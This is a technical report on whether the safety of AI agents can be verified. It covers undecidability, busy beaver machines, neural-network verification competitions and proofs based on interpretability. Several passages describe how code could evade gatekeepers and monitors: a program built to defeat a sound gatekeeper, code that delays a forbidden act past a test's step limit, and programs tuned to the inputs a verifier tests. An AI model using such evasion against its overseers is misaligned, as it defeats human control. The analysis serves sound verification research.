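A large language model on its own does not satisfy Assumption 2. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that such a computation always ends (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). The model is supposed to signal the end of its text with a special token. If it hasn't done so after a fixed number of tokens, the surrounding software stops it.

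An agent adds an outer loop that sends the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, puts their results into the model's next input, and repeats until the task is done. Melo and colleagues note that the loop has no built-in guarantee of ending, even though each call to the model ends. They also cite a 2025 classification of agents by Margaret Mitchell and others, in which the most autonomous agents can write and run their own code. An ordinary programming language can express any computation, so an agent that can write and run code freely can simulate any Turing machine, up to the limits of its computer's time and memory.

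Those limits matter for the exact theorem. Pérez-Acle suggests asking whether an agent submits code in a fully general language with no fixed bound on running time. If there is a bound, the system is finite, and a checker can in principle classify every program exactly, although this may take too much computation to be practical. Many real systems have such a bound. Ethereum, for example, limits the computation in every transaction.

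Whether an agent's language contains a harmful operation depends on what operators connect the agent to. A coding agent's language contains one if the agent can access the fund's bank account, but may contain none if the agent runs on an isolated computer with no valuable data, as long as the isolation holds.

Even an agent that satisfies both parts of Assumption 2 might refuse to run some programs, and which ones it refuses depends on its weights. CSER similarly says that a superintelligence would choose routines that help it solve its problems. Undecidability does not rule out a reader proving something about those choices, but it gives no reason to trust them either.

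"Every program" becomes a realistic requirement when software has to approve each program that a coding agent writes, since nobody knows in advance which programs will come. Pérez-Acle calls such software a gatekeeper, and shows how to write a harmless program that a given sound gatekeeper will never approve:

```
search for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof that this program is safe
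if the search succeeds, do the forbidden act
```

If the search succeeded, the gatekeeper would have accepted proof that a harmful program was safe, which a sound gatekeeper never does. So the search goes on forever and the program does nothing bad, but there is no evidence of this that the gatekeeper would accept. The program consists of the gatekeeper's code and an addition whose length hardly depends on the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple gatekeepers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. The additions were 938 to 949 characters long, and none of the four gatekeepers approved the program written against it.

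A gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. Programmers then have to rewrite some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Programs that defeat a simple test seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and left out those whose behaviour he could not settle. Only 1.6% performed the forbidden act. Among programs of 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A test of 128 steps missed none at any length. But random programs are a poor guide to the code of an agent trying to get something past the gatekeeper, because that agent could write code that waits until step 129 to perform the forbidden act.

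### Building agents that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify every AI system, and try to turn this into advice for designers. They ask about *inner alignment*, which is whether a system does what its objective requires, assuming its designers have stated the objective perfectly. They represent the objective as a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A general verifier would have to determine, for every system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They show that no such verifier can exist, using a system that, like Cohen's virus, does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

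Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture, rather than try to impose it on an arbitrary system afterwards. One method is to start with a few components proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Another is to filter the system's output. A judge examines the output, and if the judge rejects it, the filter substitutes a default output that the judge accepts. Like the check on transfers, the filter works whatever goes on inside the system, but the system has to finish before the judge has anything to examine. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

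Designing an agent for verification is sensible because it makes a proof much easier to find, but undecidability doesn't make it necessary. The general result doesn't rule out finding a proof about a finished agent. For example, nobody designed the x + 1 variant of the Collatz program with verification in mind, and the proof that it is safe took one paragraph.

The paper's title makes a bolder claim, that halting resolves the problem. Melo and colleagues write that once a system is certain to halt, its other non-trivial properties become decidable too, but this is not true in general. The last section described a family of programs that halt on every input but whose safety is undecidable, because each has infinitely many inputs. The paper's worked example avoids this by fixing the input length at L bits, so a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs.

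One of their proposals does supply what is missing: a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. If an agent reads one symbol at a time and stops within k steps, it can read at most k symbols, so it has only finitely many possible runs. But if operators kept restarting it and gave it the notes from its previous run each time, they would rebuild the endless loop.

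Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a utility function U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees that the agent eventually halts. The guarantee holds only if the agent acts to maximise U, and the original question was whether a system pursues its stated objective. Halting the agent with a counter outside its control doesn't depend on what it pursues.

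Halting isn't necessary for safety either. The interpreter that skips transfers may run forever, and the proof that it moves no money still applies.

### From one finite machine to all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability remains a problem even for finite systems that always halt. He grants that a checker can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though perhaps only with an infeasible amount of computation. But he thinks an agent that modifies itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might become, and he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that no algorithm can provide one.

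Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about *finite structures*. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations that hold among them. Sentences about these structures use the relations, words like "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every object" and "for some object". Trakhtenbrot proved that if the sentences can use at least one relation between pairs of objects, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

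The proof again depends on halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, using objects to represent moments of time and squares of the tape, and relations to record M's state, head position and tape symbols. The sentence states that the run starts correctly, that each moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M eventually halts. If M halts, its run uses finitely many moments and squares, so some finite structure makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure makes it true, so its negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore identify every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

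So the theorem covers every sentence as well as every finite structure. The task may be easy for a single sentence. For example, "Any object that is related to every object is related to itself" is obviously true in structures of any size. Similarly, the interpreter that skips transfers is safe with any amount of memory, so moving it to a larger computer would not require a new proof. Someone who reads one disclosed system that will run on one known machine doesn't even need a guarantee for all sizes.

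### Agents that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns the current version of a program into the next one. He proves that, for certain rules and properties, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it and its next version both have the property or both lack it. His proof assumes that if two programs compute the same thing, their next versions do too. The answer then depends only on what the current program computes, and Rice's theorem applies.

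That assumption doesn't fit most agents that edit their own code. Such an agent changes its text or its weights, so two agents that behave identically today may behave differently after the same kind of edit if their texts differ. Without the assumption, the question may still be undecidable for some rules, but this proof doesn't establish that.

The theorem as stated also doesn't cover ordinary safety properties. It covers only properties that a program lacks if it never returns a result, such as answering every input, but a program that never does anything is safe. The same proof still works for a safety property if the rule turns some safe program into an unsafe one, while a program that does nothing stays safe under the rule.

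The larger problem is once more the word "every". The reader of a self-modifying agent has one program and one rule, since the rule is part of the disclosed code. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and is therefore no longer general. A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Let the required property be that the program answers every input, and let c be the current version. The rule produces this next version:

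```
read n
run c on input 0
if the result was 0, repeat for ever
run c on input n and return its result plus 1
```

Suppose the first version returns n + 1. On input 0 it returns 1, so the next version returns n + 2, the one after that n + 3, and so on. Each version computes a different function, but all of them answer every input, because a version that returns n + k, with k at least 1, always leads to one that returns n + k + 1. The rule still satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. For instance, it ruins a program that returns n, because that program returns 0 on input 0. So no algorithm can predict the rule's effect on every program, but the argument above proves that all future versions of this particular program answer every input.

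Gumbau Mezquita also describes a more practical danger. If each new version starts work before anyone has finished checking it, there will always be a period when an unchecked version is acting. The remedy, as he says, is to make the agent wait, for example until a machine has checked a proof that the change is safe. Waiting slows the agent down, and it will have to give up some good changes that it cannot prove safe.

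### Supervisors and their supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on never produces a guarantee, however long the chain. He says a supervisor weaker than the agent will miss some violations, and one strong enough to notice them must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, which nobody can certify either.

His case against weak supervisors rests on a result about testing. He considers verifiers that only observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such verifier, he constructs a sequence of programs that behave well on exactly the inputs it tests and badly on all others. The verifier approves all of these programs, although they are all unsafe. This is a good reason not to rely on black-box tests whose inputs the agent can work out in advance.

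He then claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way, because it cannot inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads code doesn't have to check inputs one by one. The even-or-odd analysis covered all of them in a few steps. The programs in his sequence must also contain some way to work out which inputs the verifier will test, and a verifier that reads the code could look for it.

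The argument against strong supervisors assumes that each one modifies itself, but a supervisor doesn't have to. The last member of the chain could be an unchanging program that only checks formal proofs and leaves the difficult work of finding them to the agents below it.

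## Short programs whose behaviour nobody can settle

Someone checking a single program needs only a proof about that program, not a method that works for every program. For some programs nobody has found such a proof, even though the code fits on one line and each step is easy to follow.

As with the Collatz program, the question is trivially decidable, because either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* shows how little this means with the example of a one-state machine defined to halt at once if a certain set theory is inconsistent and to run forever otherwise. The definition picks out one of two trivial machines, but finding out which one requires knowing whether the theory is consistent.

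The important question for the reader is whether the answer is provable, and a program's behaviour can be provable in one formal system but not in another.

### The longest run of a five-state machine

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game that produces programs whose behaviour is hard to determine. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starts on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever and the rest halt. The *busy beaver* number S(n) is the largest number of steps any halting machine takes.

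Anyone who knew S(n) could find out whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. So no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But each value is a whole number, and people can try to prove what it is. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Aaronson explains that it repeatedly applies a rule much like Collatz's to a number x, starting from 0. If x is a multiple of 3, the machine replaces it with (5x + 18)/3. If dividing x by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the machine replaces x with (5x + 22)/3, and if the remainder is 2, it halts. The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2.

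Proving that S(5) is 47,176,870 required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. An online collaboration, bbchallenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, completed this in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

Five-state machines have about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables, but most are redundant. The collaboration started with an empty table and ran the machine until it needed a missing instruction. It then made a copy of the table for each way to fill in that instruction and continued with each copy. Instructions that a machine never reaches stay blank, so one check covers all the tables that differ only in those instructions. The method also skips tables that only rename another table's states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

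Contributors then wrote programs called deciders, which take a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". In this report's terms, a decider is a sound but incomplete verifier. The simplest decider runs a machine for a limited time and checks whether it halts or starts to repeat itself, either in the same place or further along the tape. It settled 97% of the machines.

The other deciders use abstract interpretation. They look for a set of configurations (tape contents, head position and state) that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and cannot be left by any step of the machine. A machine with such a set never halts. The even-or-odd analysis of the program that adds 2 worked the same way, with "x is even" as the set. A decider that describes tapes by the short strings of symbols that can occur on them settled about six million machines. For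 40 harder ones, contributors searched for suitable sets separately, and the final proof only checks that each set has the three properties.

Another 183 machines halt after long runs. Every decider failed on thirteen others, so contributors wrote a separate proof for each that it runs forever. One of these, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

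A contributor known as mxdys formalised all this in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean and now called Rocq. Coq checks that the deciders and the program that lists the machines are correct, then runs them as part of the proof. The whole check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file, which contains the theorem and the definitions it uses.

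### Antihydra

With six states the method has run into machines whose halting depends on unsolved mathematics. The best known is *Antihydra*, which mxdys noticed in June 2024. This is its entire table:

```
1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA
```

The six groups list the instructions for states A to F. The first instruction in each group applies when the machine reads 0, and the second when it reads 1. The instruction 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B". The dashes mark a missing instruction, and the machine halts if it ever reaches that point.

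Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what the machine does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves the rules and gives a short program that halts if and only if Antihydra does. In the notation used here, it is:

```
h := 8
c := 0
repeat:
    if h is even, c := c + 2; otherwise c := c − 1
    if c = −1, stop
    h := 3h / 2, rounded down
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and those of c begin 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. The program stops if h has ever taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones. If the program were changed to empty a pension fund instead of stopping, asking whether it is safe would be the same as asking whether the original ever stops.

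As in the Collatz problem, each step of Antihydra depends on whether a number is odd or even, and a simple multiplication scrambles the pattern of odd and even. Unlike in Collatz, the number h never comes back down, since it grows by about half in every round. A proof would need to control how often odd values occur, which nobody knows how to do. BusyBeaverWiki relates the difficulty to another long-standing open problem, Kurt Mahler's question about the fractional parts of a number multiplied repeatedly by 3/2.

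If odd and even values were as random as fair coin flips, Antihydra would almost certainly run forever. Let r be the chance that c ever falls by one from its present value. Half the time it falls immediately. Otherwise it rises by two, and then has to fall by one three times. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, whose relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. People have simulated 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, after which c was above 2^37. Under the coin-flip assumption, the chance that it ever gets back down to −1 is less than r raised to the power 2^37, a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros before its first nonzero digit.

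As with the Collatz problem, such odds are not a proof. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when someone has proved that it won't. For another six-state machine, even a good model gives about a 40% chance of halting, which isn't much help.

The number of unsettled machines is still falling. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one, and Antihydra was among them. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that simulates a machine, guesses a compact rule for its behaviour and proves in Lean that the rule is exact. The system found Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. Nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts, so a reader can know exactly what a program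 does at every step without knowing whether it will ever do a particular thing.

None of this shows that a proof is impossible. In 1963 Radó called the prospects for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard and colleagues, who know this history, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

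### Programs that set theory cannot settle

For other programs, logicians can show that a particular formal system contains no proof of their behaviour. Let T be a formal system that can handle basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, and consider this program:

```
M:
    repeat:
        write out the next proof in T
        if it proves "M never stops", stop
```

If T proved that M never stops, M would eventually find the proof and stop. T can prove each step of any finite run, so it would also prove that M stops, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof. M therefore searches forever, and "M never stops" is true but T cannot prove it. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a similar argument, and Pérez-Acle's program for defeating a gatekeeper uses the same idea.

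This is a form of the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Every consistent system of this kind leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. If T could prove its own consistency, the argument in the last paragraph would give a proof in T that M never stops.

Most mathematicians take Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) as the foundation of their subject, usually adding the axiom of choice to get ZFC. The added axiom doesn't change which machines can be proved to run forever. A machine that lists all the theorems of ZF and halts if it reaches "0 = 1" runs forever exactly when ZF is consistent. So by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

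Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first such machine of a definite, modest size, with 7,910 states. They saved states by having it search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, which the logician Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. If ZFC could prove that this machine runs forever, it could also prove its own consistency. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that Friedman never published a proof of the result they relied on. Within weeks, Stefan O'Rear had a 748-state machine that searches directly for a contradiction in ZF and doesn't need Friedman's statement.

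The record for the smallest machine that ZF cannot settle stood at 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026. On 21 October Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced it to 215, and the wiki links a Rocq file that verifies the result. Since ZF cannot settle that machine, it cannot prove the value of S(215), or of S(n) for any larger n. It can prove the value of S(5). Nobody knows where between 5 and 215 it first fails, though Aaronson conjectures that it cannot prove the value of S(20). It might already be unable to settle Antihydra. Conway showed that no algorithm can answer every question in a family of Collatz-like problems, but as Dos Santos and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that set theory is unable to settle any particular machine.

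The 215-state machine's behaviour is easier to settle than Antihydra's. Anyone who relies on ordinary mathematics already assumes that ZF is consistent, and if we add that assumption to ZF as an axiom, we can prove that the machine never halts. Nobody knows of an axiom that would help with Antihydra, apart from ones that more or less assume the answer.

### Whether an agent is likely to be such a program

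Contributors found Antihydra while working through about 33 billion six-state machines, rather than writing it to do a job, and other people built the set-theory machines specifically so that their behaviour would be unprovable. Aaronson remarks that human programmers explore only "tiny corners" of the space of possible programs, and that good practice often means making those corners smaller. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will end, such as a list getting shorter in every round, and that reason is the outline of a proof.

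Ordinary software can still run into open problems. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a trustee with an interest in mathematics asks the pension fund's agent to look for an exception, the agent will start a search that nobody can prove will run forever. The search doesn't endanger the fund if its result can't trigger a transfer. The agent's safety becomes an open problem only if the agent would do something harmful on finding an exception. A reader who insists on proof would refuse such an agent, and an honest designer could remove the link between the search and the harmful act. The agent is a danger to readers who approve any program in which they have found nothing wrong.

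It is harder to say where a trained neural network belongs. None of the busy beaver results concerns one, so the comparison has to rest on how the programs are produced. One reason to group networks with Antihydra is that training selects weights for how well the outputs score, much as the busy beaver game selects machines for how long they run, and neither process considers whether people can understand the result. Blanchard and colleagues compare the algorithms they found to deep-sea life, which people discover only by exploring, and that description might also fit a network's inner workings.

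On the other hand, the busy beaver game rewards very long runs, and machines with very long runs tend to be hard to analyse. Training instead rewards outputs that people find useful. It also works in small steps, and relies on the fact that a small change to the weights usually changes the output only a little, whereas changing one instruction can turn Antihydra into a machine that halts at once. Even blind enumeration produces mostly easy programs; the simplest decider settled 97% of five-state machines. Each pass through a network ends, so an endless search like Antihydra's could arise only in the agent's outer loop.

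But a network has billions of weights, and nobody knows how quickly hard cases become common as programs grow. Every two-symbol machine with five states, started on a blank tape, has been settled, which Blanchard and colleagues call surprising and lucky, but hundreds with six states have not. If someone reduced a question about a real network's behaviour to an open mathematical problem, as Racheline did for Antihydra, that would be evidence for the first view. Regularly proving useful safety properties of large networks would be evidence for the second.

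## Finite programs: the cost of checking and the gain from reading the code

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so an agent that runs on one has finitely many possible states, and a checker can in principle go through them all. If the program takes no input after it starts, the checker can follow it until it stops, prints "bad", or returns to an earlier state and begins to repeat itself.

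This helps little in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of ordinary text, has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that went through 10^18 states a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to visit them all. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has so many possible states that the number has roughly 40 billion digits.

The check needs only about twice as much memory as the program, though. The checker can run the program and count its steps. After 2^300 steps some state must have occurred twice, so if nothing bad has happened by then, it never will. The counter takes about 300 bits, about as much memory as the program itself uses.

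Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. A question is *PSPACE-hard* if every question in PSPACE has a fast translation into it. Whether a program with limited memory ever prints "bad" is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method that answered it for every such program would lead to a fast method for every question in PSPACE. Few researchers believe that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

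An agent that works in a loop and keeps notes raises questions of this kind. A single pass through its neural network always ends, so it should be easier to check.

### Why one pass is still hard to check

A question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check fast. "Can this network ever produce a forbidden output?" is in NP because an input that produces such an output is enough evidence. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method can translate every other question in NP into it. Nobody knows a fast method that answers every case of an NP-complete question. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

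Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking neural networks built from *ReLU* neurons is NP-complete. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof uses 3-SAT, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

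To turn a puzzle into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause above, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each clause, their outputs add up to the number of broken clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 could make this count wrong, so for each input x the network also adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The total can reach 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. If 0 is the forbidden output, anyone who can check every network fast can solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

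A single input can show that a network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. If every safe network had one, then NP would equal *coNP*, the class of questions in which every "no" has short evidence, and most researchers doubt that. So even if the program's author offers to supply a proof, there may be none short enough to supply.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, and tells general readers that for powerful AI the check could therefore take longer than the age of the universe. This is possible in the worst case. But NP-completeness and coNP-completeness describe the difficulty of finding a method that works on every network, including those that encode the hardest puzzles. They don't tell us how long it would take to check a particular network.

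### What tools can verify now

Since 2020, researchers have held a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the most successful tools combine rough bounds with repeated splitting. For example, a tool might have to check that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never gives a negative output for x between 0 and 1.

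ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. From these ranges alone the output could be as low as −0.5, so the tool can't yet return "safe". It then splits the problem at x = 0.5. In the lower half, ReLU(x − 0.5) is always 0, so the output can't be negative. In the upper half, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5, so the output can't be negative there either. These calculations cover infinitely many inputs.

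Splitting can produce too many cases to check. One set of networks in the competition, called ACAS Xu, advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons that can be on or off, giving 2^300 conceivable combinations, as many as the states of a 300-bit memory. Far fewer can occur because the network has only five inputs, and a good bound rules out many at once. When Katz and colleagues first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

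The competition also included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles of up to 100 variables, in much the way described above. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10^30 attempts, but four tools settled all 100 networks.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Its results on some of the networks were:

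| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
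| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. The type of network and the choice of questions both matter. The team that set the vision transformer questions had removed those that a simple method could answer, so the 61.5% is not a success rate for typical questions. All 36 answers about traffic signs were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of those networks safe on any question.

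Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. But those questions contained almost no known counterexamples, so a faulty tool could answer "safe" every time without anyone noticing. Ladner and colleagues counted ten incorrect results from ACT on other networks, and one from the winner.

Even a correct "safe" verdict usually covers very little. Most of the image questions are about whether small changes to one picture could change the network's label for it, so a proof about one picture gives no information about the next. The controller certificates cover more, because they must hold for every state within fixed limits, but those systems have only two to six state variables.

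The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One of them recognises when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools checked only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, not the far larger language model. The tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, though some of these may be lists of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

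Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. The competition used six image classifiers trained this way. On one test set, the best of them labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and that small changes to the image would not affect it. Across all six classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 checks hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

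### Transformers and texts of any length

Large language models use a design called the *transformer*. At each position in a text, a transformer's attention heads score the other positions and combine information from them according to the scores. A transformer can in theory process a text of any length, unlike an image classifier that takes a fixed number of pixels.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text and either accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. If acceptance stands for the bad outcome, this is the same as asking whether the transformer is unsafe.

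If texts can be any length and arithmetic is exact, it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. The proof uses puzzles in which patterned tiles must be laid so that neighbours match. These puzzles can encode the run of a Turing machine. The transformer reads a text that lists the tiles in order and accepts it if they form a correct solution. Checking one proposed solution is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every puzzle whether a solution exists. The problem stays undecidable even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

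Real transformers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues prove that this makes the question decidable for texts of any length, because the transformer can represent only finitely many positions and its labels for them must eventually repeat. But the question is *NEXPTIME-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every question whose "yes" answers can be confirmed by evidence of up to exponential length. No fast method can answer such a question in every case, and the proof of this does not depend on P ≠ NP.

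Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable. The question is NP-complete when running time is measured against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete when it is measured against the number of digits in the limit. The difference is large because a limit of one million has only seven digits. Deployed language models have both fixed precision and a limit on input length, so the question is decidable for a single pass, and the obstacle is the computing time needed to answer it.

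### Shorter proofs from understanding

The tools in the competition treat the weights just as numbers to bound. Someone who understands why a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

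*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proves lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each, there are 64^4 lists, or about 16.8 million. Running a transformer on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer.

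The network's weights show that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and that the rest of the network copies the number that receives the most attention. A proof can use this to group similar lists and check only the worst case in each group. The computation required then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

The team compared 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a better bound. The main difficulty was that the real weights never exactly match a simple description. The leftover errors have no pattern that a proof could use, so it has to bound each one by its worst case, and these worst cases add up.

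Later work applied the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended it to the ReLU layers of transformers that add numbers whose sums wrap around as on a clock. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks.

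These results on understanding are encouraging, but they are far from a safety proof for an agent. The networks are tiny, and a guarantee of 95% accuracy does not limit what happens in the other 5% of cases, where a fund manager could empty the fund.

### Reading a threshold

The proofs above all need white-box access because they use the weights. Some people who argue that safety can't be verified overlook what this access allows. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (fast, in the sense used here) all at once. A method can have any two of these properties.

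The computational part of the argument rests on a result by Katz and colleagues. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can be both sound and complete for every ReLU network. This alone establishes the trilemma, but only for methods that must handle every network. Agarwal accepts that the relevant limit for deployed language models is NP-hardness, not Rice's theorem.

Agarwal also claims that there is a separate statistical barrier, which would remain even if P = NP. The example is a program that stores one number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A program with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who tries n inputs always leaves an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned programs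 falls in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject every aligned program whose θ is in the lower half of the gap.

Like Gumbau Mezquita's result about finite tests, this counts only against black-box testing. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so a verifier for this program can read θ and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and very fast. The barrier appears only because the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system by querying it. The claim that the barrier would survive P = NP fails for the same reason, because if P = NP, a fast method could use the weights to answer every question that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete.

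Agarwal offers an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons was required to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A bounding method without splitting could prove this for a smaller square covering 49% of the area, but not for one covering 64% or more. The method reads the weights and failed because the ranges it computes from them are too wide. It never queries the network at sample inputs, so its failure can't be an instance of the statistical barrier. Splitting the square into smaller pieces, as the competition tools do with much larger networks, might complete the proof or find an input where the requirement fails.

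Agarwal also recommends stating which inputs and which specification a safety claim covers. That is good advice whether or not the statistical barrier exists.

### When code shows more than behaviour

The number θ is easy to find because the program is simple. Real code may be much harder to understand, and a developer might make it so on purpose. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the text. Ideally, a reader would learn nothing from the new text that they couldn't learn by running the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program.

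Their idea needs only two short programs. Choose two very long secret numbers, α and β:

```
C:
    read a number x
    if x = α, return β; otherwise return 0

D:
    read a program p
    run p on input α for a limited time
    if the result is β, return 1; otherwise return 0
```

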